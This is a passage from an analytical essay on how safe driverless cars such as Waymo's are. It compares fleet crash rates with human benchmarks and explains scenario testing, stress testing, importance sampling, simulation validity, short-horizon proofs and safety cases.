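The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes but not for errors in the human crash rate. Chance cannot explain reductions of this size, but the improvement is uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

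Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault than a count of all crashes does, because a claim depends on somebody blaming the insured driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same postcodes. Both differences were statistically significant.

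The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often didn't report minor crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the description of every Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding.

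Waymo vehicles had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower. In Austin, its overall rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The weak point is the judgement about which crashes to count. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged 577 of 736 incidents too minor to count, although police had some involvement in 16% of those 577. Including that 16% would increase the number of crashes counted by more than half. If the same proportion applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 50%. Teoh and colleagues think their method may instead count too many crashes, because police were not involved in nearly a third of those they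 had confidently judged reportable.

### Tesla and the other operators

No comparable result exists for any other company. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because the others published little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. The omission is serious because at least 41 of the driverless crashes they judged reportable involved Cruise cars, and nobody can calculate their crash rate without knowing how far Cruise drove in each city.

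Tesla files most of the federal crash reports for Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of its fleet. Even an accurate crash rate for those cars would measure the software together with the person who is supposed to supervise it, so it would reveal little about how the software drives alone, as it must in a robotaxi.

Shares of the industry total can mislead too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that Waymo accounted for 68% of federal crash reports on automated vehicles and around 49% of the miles driven. These shares suggest that Waymo crashed more than twice as often per mile as the other companies combined. But the other companies might drive on quieter streets or with a safety driver on board, and the totals don't account for these differences.

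Jang compared the types of crashes in 828 driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that reports to the regulator, with those in a national sample of human crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were less than half as common, as a share of all crashes, among driverless cars as among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, but so few crashes remained that it could be anywhere from 0 to 45. This suggests that other companies' cars also tend to be hit rather than to hit others, but it can't show whether they crash more or less often than people do.

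### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million partly by coincidence, since their figure covered all American roads, including freeways, and assumed a fleet with no deaths.

The data that Teoh and colleagues collected allow a better estimate. In their areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such involvements over Waymo's distance. Waymo's total for serious and fatal crashes together is about three, so unless a police report was missing, its number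 of fatal crashes is somewhere from zero to three:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 or fewer | 1.8% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

By the usual 5% standard, zero or one death would be good evidence of a lower death rate, but two or three would not. The calculation is rough because Waymo's mix of cities has changed since 2024 and the risk of death varies by city. Waymo has therefore driven almost enough miles to show a large reduction in deaths, but not yet enough for a confident conclusion.

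The 95% reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because the same crashes tend to cause both. But a rare fault that appeared only at high speed might add deaths without adding many injuries, and Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where speeds are highest.

### Building the human benchmark

Any reported reduction in crashes depends on the human crash rate as much as on the fleet's. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), dividing crashes by miles does not by itself make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on geography, operating conditions and how researchers construct the benchmark.

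Even the choice between counting crashes and counting vehicles can cause a large error. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

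Under-reporting works in the opposite direction. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this, which raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but leaving it out would only reduce the improvement from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

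Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the San Francisco urban area. The correction for under-reporting explains only a small part of this difference. The choice of area matters more. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's method is better in principle, because a taxi that works downtown should not have to match a suburban crash rate, but it relies on a more complicated model. Waymo's figures give a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while those of Teoh and colleagues give about 76%, based on only five Waymo crashes.

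Time of day is hard to adjust for because public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo combined crash records with commercial traffic data and found that the crash rate for human drivers was highest at weekends and at night, peaking between midnight and 4 a.m. A robotaxi fleet that does much of its driving late at night would therefore look worse than it should when compared with the all-day average for human drivers.

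Critics also object that the human average includes old cars and drunk drivers. The age of the cars makes little difference, because when the insurance study used only cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as the benchmark, the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. The quality of the drivers is a bigger problem, because British and UN rules require a car to match a competent and careful driver. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 64% when compared with careful drivers. They would need fewer than a fifth as many crashes as average drivers to match Waymo.

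Self-driving cars can also be compared with people who drive for a living. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used Uber drivers in San Francisco as one of their benchmarks. They found that self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles in its San Francisco pilot, too few for conclusions about serious injuries. Waymo now considers such comparisons potentially useful but says no public data on ride-hailing drivers cover a wide enough range of outcomes.

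### Empty cars, fault and who supplies the data

Fewer people can be hurt when a robotaxi crashes empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of the more serious driverless crashes when the car had a passenger and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone.

Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. The second point is strong, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. In the IIHS data, about half of Waymo's crashes involved an empty car. If injuries had been as common in those crashes as in the ones with passengers, injury crashes would have fallen by about 74% instead of 81%, so empty cars explain only a small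 part of the reduction.

Empty driving also reduces the public benefit of a lower crash rate per mile. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were without a passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries someone, an 82% reduction per mile is a 64% reduction per passenger mile, compared with a private car that makes no empty trips. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the ride may add to the risk on the road.

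Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault, which probably makes its driving look worse than it is. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes. A car can still contribute to being hit, for instance by braking for no reason. The IIHS data give no sign that this is common, since human drivers were hit from behind more often than Waymo's cars were, though the difference could be due to chance.

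The comparison leaves out some harm. To match police records, Waymo excludes any crash in which nothing touched its vehicle. If a Waymo car stopped in a live lane and two other cars collided while swerving round it, the crash would not count. The human figures omit such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, it would miss the crashes that result. It also leaves out harm that can occur without a crash, such as when a car blocks a junction or delays an ambulance. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

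Companies also write their own crash reports. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the descriptions in these reports and compared the results with separately coded data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies describe events. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description and on mileage supplied by Waymo. Company reports can also be incomplete. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

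Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report these crashes, that NHTSA can investigate any inconsistency, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The size of the effect is a better defence, because Waymo's true injury rate would match the human rate only if it had hidden more than 800 injury crashes or driven less than a fifth of the distance it reports. A modest bias in the descriptions is quite possible, but it could not account for most of the reduction.

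### Fewer injuries on average and correct behaviour

The evidence is good that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. People sometimes take this to mean that the cars behave correctly in each kind of situation, which is a different claim. Suppose that human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 100 million miles in one city, with these invented numbers of injuries:

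| People injured | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In vehicles | 300 | 60 | 80% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 10 | 67% fewer |
| Cyclists | 20 | 30 | 50% more |
| Total | 350 | 100 | 71% fewer |

The fleet prevents 250 injuries overall but injures more cyclists than human drivers would, perhaps because it passes them too closely. The total doesn't show this because cyclists are a small part of it. The problem would also be hard to detect early on. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have injured about 10 people, already clearly fewer than the 35 human drivers would have injured. But it would have injured about three cyclists instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

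The IIHS study found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the 95% range ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. With over five times as many miles, Waymo now reports about nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers over the same distance. So there is no sign that its cars are worse for cyclists overall. But researchers could tell only after those miles had been driven, and if the cars had been worse, the additional cyclists would already have been hurt.

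Dividing the data further leaves fewer crashes in each group, and somebody has to decide which groups matter. Deciding this means listing the situations in which a fleet must do at least as well as a human driver, and such a list is already part of a specification.

Cars can also behave wrongly many times without hurting anyone. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes without causing an injury, so these failures do not appear in its injury figures. A regulator that looked only at those figures would have had no reason to act. Conversely, a car can be in a crash without doing anything wrong, for example when it is hit from behind while waiting at a red light. To measure wrong behaviour, testers need to count how often a car acts wrongly out of all the times it meets a given situation, which requires a rule that defines the wrong action.

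An injury rate is therefore itself a short specification of one important thing, total harm, but it does not specify how the car should treat any particular person. It can also be measured only after a fleet has driven a long way among the public, which is one reason Britain rejected a numerical target for authorising vehicles. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about tests before release and recommended that developers add other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

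## Testing in simulation, searching for failures, and proof

Developers have to find most failures before a car has driven far on public roads. In a simulator, they can have a child run out from behind a parked car thousands of times in an afternoon without endangering anybody. But they have to choose which situations to simulate, and a simulated result is only useful if the same thing would happen on a real road. They also need a way to tell failure from success, which is difficult for many manoeuvres.

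### From a described situation to a test

A scenario is a described stretch of traffic, with its road, its actors and their movements. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed writing scenarios at three levels of detail. Experts describe a functional scenario in plain words. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by giving each quantity a range of values, then pick one value from each range to get a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. *SceML* (2021) illustrates the levels with a car and a bicycle at a junction:

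| Level | Description |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | The car turns right as a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane 2.5–3.5 m wide, car at 1.0–2.0 m/s, bicycle at 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane 3.0 m wide, car at 1.3 m/s, bicycle at 1.0 m/s |

A concrete scenario leaves out what the car should do, so Menzel and colleagues require testers to add the expected behaviour before using it as a test. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) similarly makes pass/fail criteria part of every test case.

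The German research project PEGASUS based its assessment method on sorting recorded traffic into logical scenarios, then testing the driving function in simulation, on proving grounds and on real roads. To avoid leaving anything out, it described each situation in six layers: the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) sets out a similar process, in which engineers look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and build test scenarios around them. The standard applies only to motorways and similar roads, not to the city streets where robotaxis do most of their driving.

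The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios. At one second of computing per test, running them all would take one computer 317 years, or 10,000 computers about 12 days. With five more parameters, the 10,000 computers would need more than 3,000 years.

Testers can save most of the work of trying every combination of values by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one test. For ten parameters with ten values each, fewer than 200 tests are enough. These tests would reveal a fault that appears whenever it is both dark and raining, but could miss one that also requires a cyclist in reflective clothing.

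Testing a parameter only at separate values leaves the values in between untested. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) points out that testers often assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a parameter changes the result only slightly. If the car passes with the bicycle at 1.0 and 1.1 m/s, testers infer that it would also pass at 1.05. This assumption is reasonable for braking distances but less so for neural networks, whose output can change sharply when their input changes slightly.

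### What coverage can mean

Testers report "coverage" to show how thoroughly they have tested, but the term has several meanings. It can mean the share of planned parameter combinations that they ran, which depends on how many they planned. Shinde and colleagues instead combine driving conditions with their 21 competencies, so a lane change in rain and a lane change at night are separate items to test. This makes untested combinations easy to see.

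Neurohr and colleagues also describe coverage statistically. Suppose testers draw 3,000 concrete tests at random from one logical scenario and the car passes them all. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for fatal crashes then gives 95% confidence that the car would fail fewer than one such test in 1,000. This result applies only to that scenario, and it describes real traffic only if the testers drew each value as often as it occurs there.

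None of these measures covers a kind of situation that nobody listed. Neurohr and colleagues say that experts cannot guarantee a complete list, however systematically they work, and recordings contain only what somebody chose to record. Even a complete list could become incomplete as new vehicles and traffic laws appear, or as people change how they drive around automated cars. Menzel and colleagues think a complete set of requirements is impossible at higher levels of automation, which is the sceptic's second premise, but they give this as an opinion in a footnote, without an argument.

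Testers can still estimate how much they have missed. If they sort 10,000 recorded traffic conflicts into types and 50 of the types occur exactly once, then about 50 in 10,000 future conflicts, or 0.5%, should be of a type they have never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It shows roughly how often a car will meet something new, as long as traffic stays the same, but not how dangerous the new situations will be. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide the types. For example, they might count driving between cones and passing a police traffic break as one type or two.

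ISO 34502 recommends searching for unknown hazards by varying known ones. This is a good way to find a worse version of a familiar problem, but it is less likely to find a different kind of problem, such as a police traffic break when the known hazard is a construction zone.

### Searching for likely failures

Random tests of a good system are mostly uneventful. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for the system to fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search works as follows:

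1. A search program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates over the next moment and how large the errors in the car's measurements are.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, gives the inaccurate measurements to the driving software and moves the car.
3. The program receives a small penalty, which is larger for a more unusual choice.
4. These steps repeat until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out. If there is no collision, the program receives a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.
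5. The program adjusts its choices to reduce the total penalty and starts again.

The penalty for failing to cause a collision is so large that the program learns to cause one, and then to do it with the least unusual behaviour.

In one version, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane and only had to keep walking to be hit, so the total penalty was just 1.7. The driving software ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road, so it braked too late. Koren and colleagues had expected this weakness, and the fix is obvious. When the pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the lane, the penalty rose to 62, because the pedestrian had to turn towards the car to be hit. The researchers blamed the pedestrian for that collision and noted that it didn't show engineers what to improve.

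The original search counted any collision as a failure, and it mostly found crashes that were not the car's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) counted only collisions in which the car had broken the rules of RSS, the safe-distance model. With this definition, the car had behaved improperly in every crash the search found, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one crash, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues also tried rewarding the search for finding crashes unlike its earlier ones, because otherwise it kept returning to cases in which a pedestrian walked up to a stopped car.

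Their definition of failure still leaves out some careless driving. Under RSS, the car's behaviour becomes improper only once a collision is imminent, so driving too fast past a row of parked vehicles would not count as a fault in itself. Which crash is most likely also depends on how pedestrians are modelled. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians keep walking in a straight line on average and don't react to the car, and a more realistic model might give a different most likely crash.

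### Estimating how often the car would crash

Stress testing can find a crash without showing how often crashes of that kind would happen on the road. Importance sampling can estimate the rate. Testers make dangerous events much more common than they really are, then give each crash less weight to correct for this. The formula is:

**crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
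| --- | --- |
| n | The number of test drives |
| Σ | Add up the results of all the drives |
| Cᵢ | 1 if drive i ended in a crash, otherwise 0 |
| xᵢ | Everything the other road users did in drive i |
| P(xᵢ) | The probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic |
| q(xᵢ) | Its probability in the test traffic |

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary drives, and the car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 2 per million drives. Testers who don't know the crash rate set the simulator so that half of all drives contain a sharp cut-in. In 10,000 drives, they get about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the ordinary frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 per million. To see 100 crashes in ordinary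 traffic, they would have needed about 50 million drives.

The method works badly when the test traffic makes some cause of crashes rarer instead of more common. Suppose a lorry also drops its load in front of the car in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary drives, and half of these cases end in a crash. The true rate is now 7 per million. If a load falls in only 1 of every million test drives, a batch of 10,000 drives will almost always contain no such crash, and the estimate will be about 2 per million, which is far too low. About once in 200 batches, a single crash with a weight of 10 will push the estimate above 1,000 per million. The estimates average out to the true rate only over many batches.

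Long drives make this worse because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all its moves. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 moves gives a weight of nearly 14,000. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios because the results vary so much.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids much of this problem. The simulated vehicles normally behave as people do in recorded traffic. A neural network determines when one of them should instead do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. All other moves keep their natural probabilities, so they don't affect the weight. The network was hard to train because very few moments in traffic have any bearing on a crash, so Feng and colleagues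 trained it only on moments when a crash was possible within a short time, such as the next second. This removed 99.78% of the moments in their basic highway experiment.

They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
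| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the simulated highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. Testing sped up by less than that because the crashes had unequal weights, so the researchers needed more of them for the same precision. The weighted results matched those from ordinary simulated traffic, including the types and severity of crashes.

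This is a large improvement on driving hundreds of millions of miles, but it measures less than real driving does. In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so the tests couldn't show how well its sensors would detect real ones. The method varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. The estimate also depends on P, the model of ordinary traffic. If sharp cut-ins happen twice as often as the testers in the earlier example believe, the true crash rate is 4 per million instead of 2, and running more simulated drives won't reveal the mistake.

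### Whether the simulator is right

A simulator combines models of the car, its sensors, the road and other people, and errors in any of them can change a result. The accuracy it needs depends on what it is used to study. Suppose the real car takes 20 metres to stop and the simulated one takes 19.5. That 2.5% error hardly matters in a study of traffic jams, but it could make the simulation show a near miss where the real car would hit a child.

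Groh, Wagner and colleagues, who worked on PEGASUS, argue that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole, and propose checking it one scenario at a time. Testers drive the scenario on a real road, reproduce it in the simulator and compare the measurements and results. If the two runs match, testers can then vary the scenario in simulation alone. This is sensible, but the most useful variations are the ones too dangerous to drive, so testers have to assume that the simulator remains accurate beyond the cases they compared. ISO 34505 also includes a check, after each virtual test, on whether the simulation was valid.

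Other road users are hard to simulate because they react to what the car under test does. In a simple replay of recorded traffic, every vehicle repeats its recorded movements, so if the car under test brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may hit it. Testers therefore need a model of how people respond. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a learned model that reproduced the rates, types and severity of crashes in a complex urban setting. The researchers warn that people may drive differently around automated cars, which could make such a model wrong about the interactions testers want to study.

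Newer simulators also learn what the car's sensors would record. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images, and sometimes lidar data, from the previous ones and the car's actions. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, published GAIA-2, which lets engineers set the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo announced its own world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, in February 2026, and Baidu has launched one for its robotaxis. World models can show a car situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage, such as a flooded street at night. They are especially useful for testing end-to-end models, which need realistic images and not just a list of objects.

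Realistic images can be misleading, though. If a pedestrian walks behind a van in a generated video and never reappears, the car will pass a test it might have failed on a real street. Testers also have to work out from the images where each pedestrian is, which they would know exactly in a hand-built simulator. World models learn mostly from uneventful driving, so their predictions are least reliable in collisions and skids. Testers also can't learn how often a scene occurs by generating it, so they still need another source for P before they can estimate a crash rate.

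### Proof over the next few seconds

A test checks one course of events, while a proof can cover every course of events that its assumptions allow. Reachability analysis does this by calculating everywhere a road user could be at each future moment. Suppose an oncoming car is doing 15 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It could then be anywhere in these stretches of road:

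| Time from now | Shortest distance travelled | Longest distance travelled | Length of the stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 11 m | 16 m | 5 m |
| 2 seconds | 14 m | 34 m | 20 m |
| 3 seconds | 14 m | 54 m | 40 m |

These stretches grow so quickly that a car could rarely prove a whole overtaking manoeuvre safe before starting it. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, avoid this problem by verifying a short piece of the plan and a way out of it. Several times a second, their software does the following:

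1. It calculates everywhere that other road users could go without breaking traffic rules.
2. It checks that the next part of the car's planned path stays clear of all those places.
3. It looks for a fallback path that leads from the end of that part to a safe state, such as standing still, and also stays clear.
4. If it finds one, the car carries out the plan. If not, the car follows the fallback from the previous round, which the software has already verified.

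The proof is by induction, as in RSS. The car starts with a safe fallback and gives it up only once it has another. Pek and colleagues call the result legal safety, meaning that the car never causes a crash as long as everyone else follows the rules. In their tests on recorded urban traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even when its main planner did not account for other road users.

This is a strong result because the proof doesn't depend on how the main planner works. A developer could use an end-to-end model that nobody understands and rely on a much smaller program to reject its dangerous plans, as Koopman and Wagner recommended. But the proof covers only collisions that would be the car's fault. A car that stopped for a school bus and then drove past it could still be legally safe in this sense, unless somebody had added a rule about school buses.

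The proof also depends on a complete list of road users. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the software calculates no reachable area for that cyclist and may approve a path through them. Engineers can account for people the car cannot see by assuming that somebody might step out from behind every parked vehicle, but they then have to decide how fast that person might move. If they assume walking speed, the guarantee doesn't cover a running child, but allowing for a sprint would make the car crawl along any street with parked cars.

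### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof holds only while its assumptions do, so engineers can have the car check those assumptions as it drives. A monitor can compare how hard the car brakes with the braking the proof assumed, or look for objects that the lidar detects and the cameras don't. It can also check whether other road users follow the rules. If a driver crosses a solid line, the software can stop assuming that this driver will stay in lane and recalculate where that driver's vehicle could go. Harper and colleagues designed their Highway Code checks to run on live sensor data as well as in simulation, partly so that investigators could establish whether a car was obeying the rules at the time of an incident.

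Some assumptions, such as how much grip the road has, can only be tested when it is too late. A monitor that uses the same cameras as the planner may miss a cyclist the planner has missed.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that makes ten checks a second, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If each alarm makes the car stop, the monitor will create a new hazard. Engineers can require an alarm to persist before the car responds, but this delays the response, as Uber's one-second hold on braking did in Tempe.

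### Deciding which outcome is wrong

In software testing, an "oracle" is a way of deciding whether a result is correct. A calculator is easy to test because testers can check its answers with arithmetic. A simulator can produce a million drives overnight, but somebody has to supply a rule for deciding which of them went wrong. Every method described so far depends on such a rule.

The stress tests and the crash statistics both showed that counting collisions is not enough. ISO 34502 offers two kinds of test objective: a maximum rate for some measurable hazardous behaviour, and a reference model such as a competent and careful driver. Either way, a developer has to turn the judgement into numbers, commonly by failing a drive when the time to collision falls below a limit. The European Commission tested such measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according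 to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision got a score of 0.832, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen crash a higher danger rating than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. That is useful for monitoring a fleet but too unreliable to decide whether a particular drive was acceptable.

Testers can avoid some of these judgements by comparing two versions of the software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) extended the search to situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. This kind of test might have suited Waymo's August 2025 release. If the old software stayed behind a stopped school bus and the new software drove off, engineers would only have had to decide which was right in that one case. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Comparison is also harder when the same software behaves differently on repeated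 runs, and Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that reproducibility is a concern with end-to-end systems.

In a metamorphic test, testers run the software twice, changing the input in a way that should have no effect, or a known effect, on the result. They then check whether the two results differ as expected, so they don't need to know the correct result for either run. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), Zhou and Sun added ten random points to laser scans, all outside the area that mattered for driving. In about 3% of cases, Baidu's Apollo software then failed to detect an obstacle it had found before the points were added. This showed that something was wrong, even though nobody had specified how the car should drive.

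These tests still need a rule about what should make no difference, but such a rule is often much easier to write than a rule for good driving. Almost everyone would agree that the colour of a pedestrian's coat shouldn't affect whether the car stops. Other cases are less clear. A car should probably slow down when it starts to rain, but metamorphic tests were supposed to avoid questions like how much it should slow down. The software can also pass by being consistently wrong, for example by ignoring pedestrians whatever the colour of their coats.

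Developers can also ask people to judge how a car drives. In 2025 Waymo published a dataset of rare situations in which human raters had scored several possible paths through each scene. A driving model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This captures preferences that nobody has written down, such as holding still when pedestrians walk up to the car. However, people cannot review a million simulated drives, and they disagree, as the annotators in the study by Chang and colleagues did. Raters also see only the scene in front of them, so they may approve a slightly close pass that would injure many cyclists if a whole fleet repeated it.

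## The safety case as an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

A company that wants to launch a robotaxi may have millions of simulated drives, a proof about following distance, some track tests and a record of road miles. These measure different things, so nobody can simply add them up. Somebody has to argue from this evidence to a decision, and a safety case is that argument in writing. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

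A safety case is an argument that relies on documents such as test reports, certificates and proofs, which people sometimes mistake for the safety case itself. A test report records what the car did, for instance that it stayed out of a closed lane in 3,000 simulated drives. A certificate is an organisation's declaration that the car, or the way its developer works, meets a standard. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the safety case, the developer has to explain why the simulated drives resemble real ones, why meeting the standard makes the car safer and why the proof's assumptions hold on the road. New evidence can overturn this argument at any time, so the developer has to keep revising it.

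### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to argue that its car responds safely to closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do in 2026. The company defines "safely" as entering fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes the car meets, and slowing down and leaving if it does enter one. An invented argument for this claim might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
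| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's list of closures covers the ways in which freeway lanes close | Highway manuals and 2,000 closures recorded on the road | Future closures will resemble the recorded ones |
| The car recognises every closure on the list in time | 3,000 simulated closures, drawn at random, without a miss | Simulated cones and signs look like real ones to the sensors |
| Once the car has recognised a closure, it stays out | A check that the planner ranks closures above merging traffic | No other part of the software can override the planner |
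| If the car enters anyway, it slows down and leaves | 200 track tests | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds |

Engineers call a doubt that would break the argument a defeater. Suppose the list contains only closures marked by cones, barriers or signs, and omits police traffic breaks. The car could pass every simulated test and still try to get past the officers, as a Waymo car did in November. The test results would be accurate, but the top claim would be false because the list was incomplete. Another kind of defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim. If the simulated cones are brighter than real ones, 3,000 successes are weak evidence that the car will handle a dirty cone at night.

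The missing traffic break is a gap in the specification, and it affects every sub-claim that refers to the list of hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the list can be trusted, and another for the description of the operating conditions. The definition of "safely" can also be inadequate. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" outside their method and assume that an acceptable one exists. In the example, the company chose the limit of one in 1,000 itself. If its fleet meets 5,000 closures a week, it could enter nearly five closed lanes every week and still meet the company's definition of "safely".

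However, the company only has to give good reasons to think that whatever is missing from its list adds little risk, not prove that the list is complete. If 4 of the 2,000 recorded closures were of a type that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 0.2% of future closures, or ten a week for this fleet, will be of a type the company has never seen. The company would then need evidence about what the car does at an unfamiliar closure, which is more manageable than listing every type of closure. This is the best answer a safety case offers to the sceptic, but it depends on the first assumption in the table.

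### UL 4600 and its performance indicators

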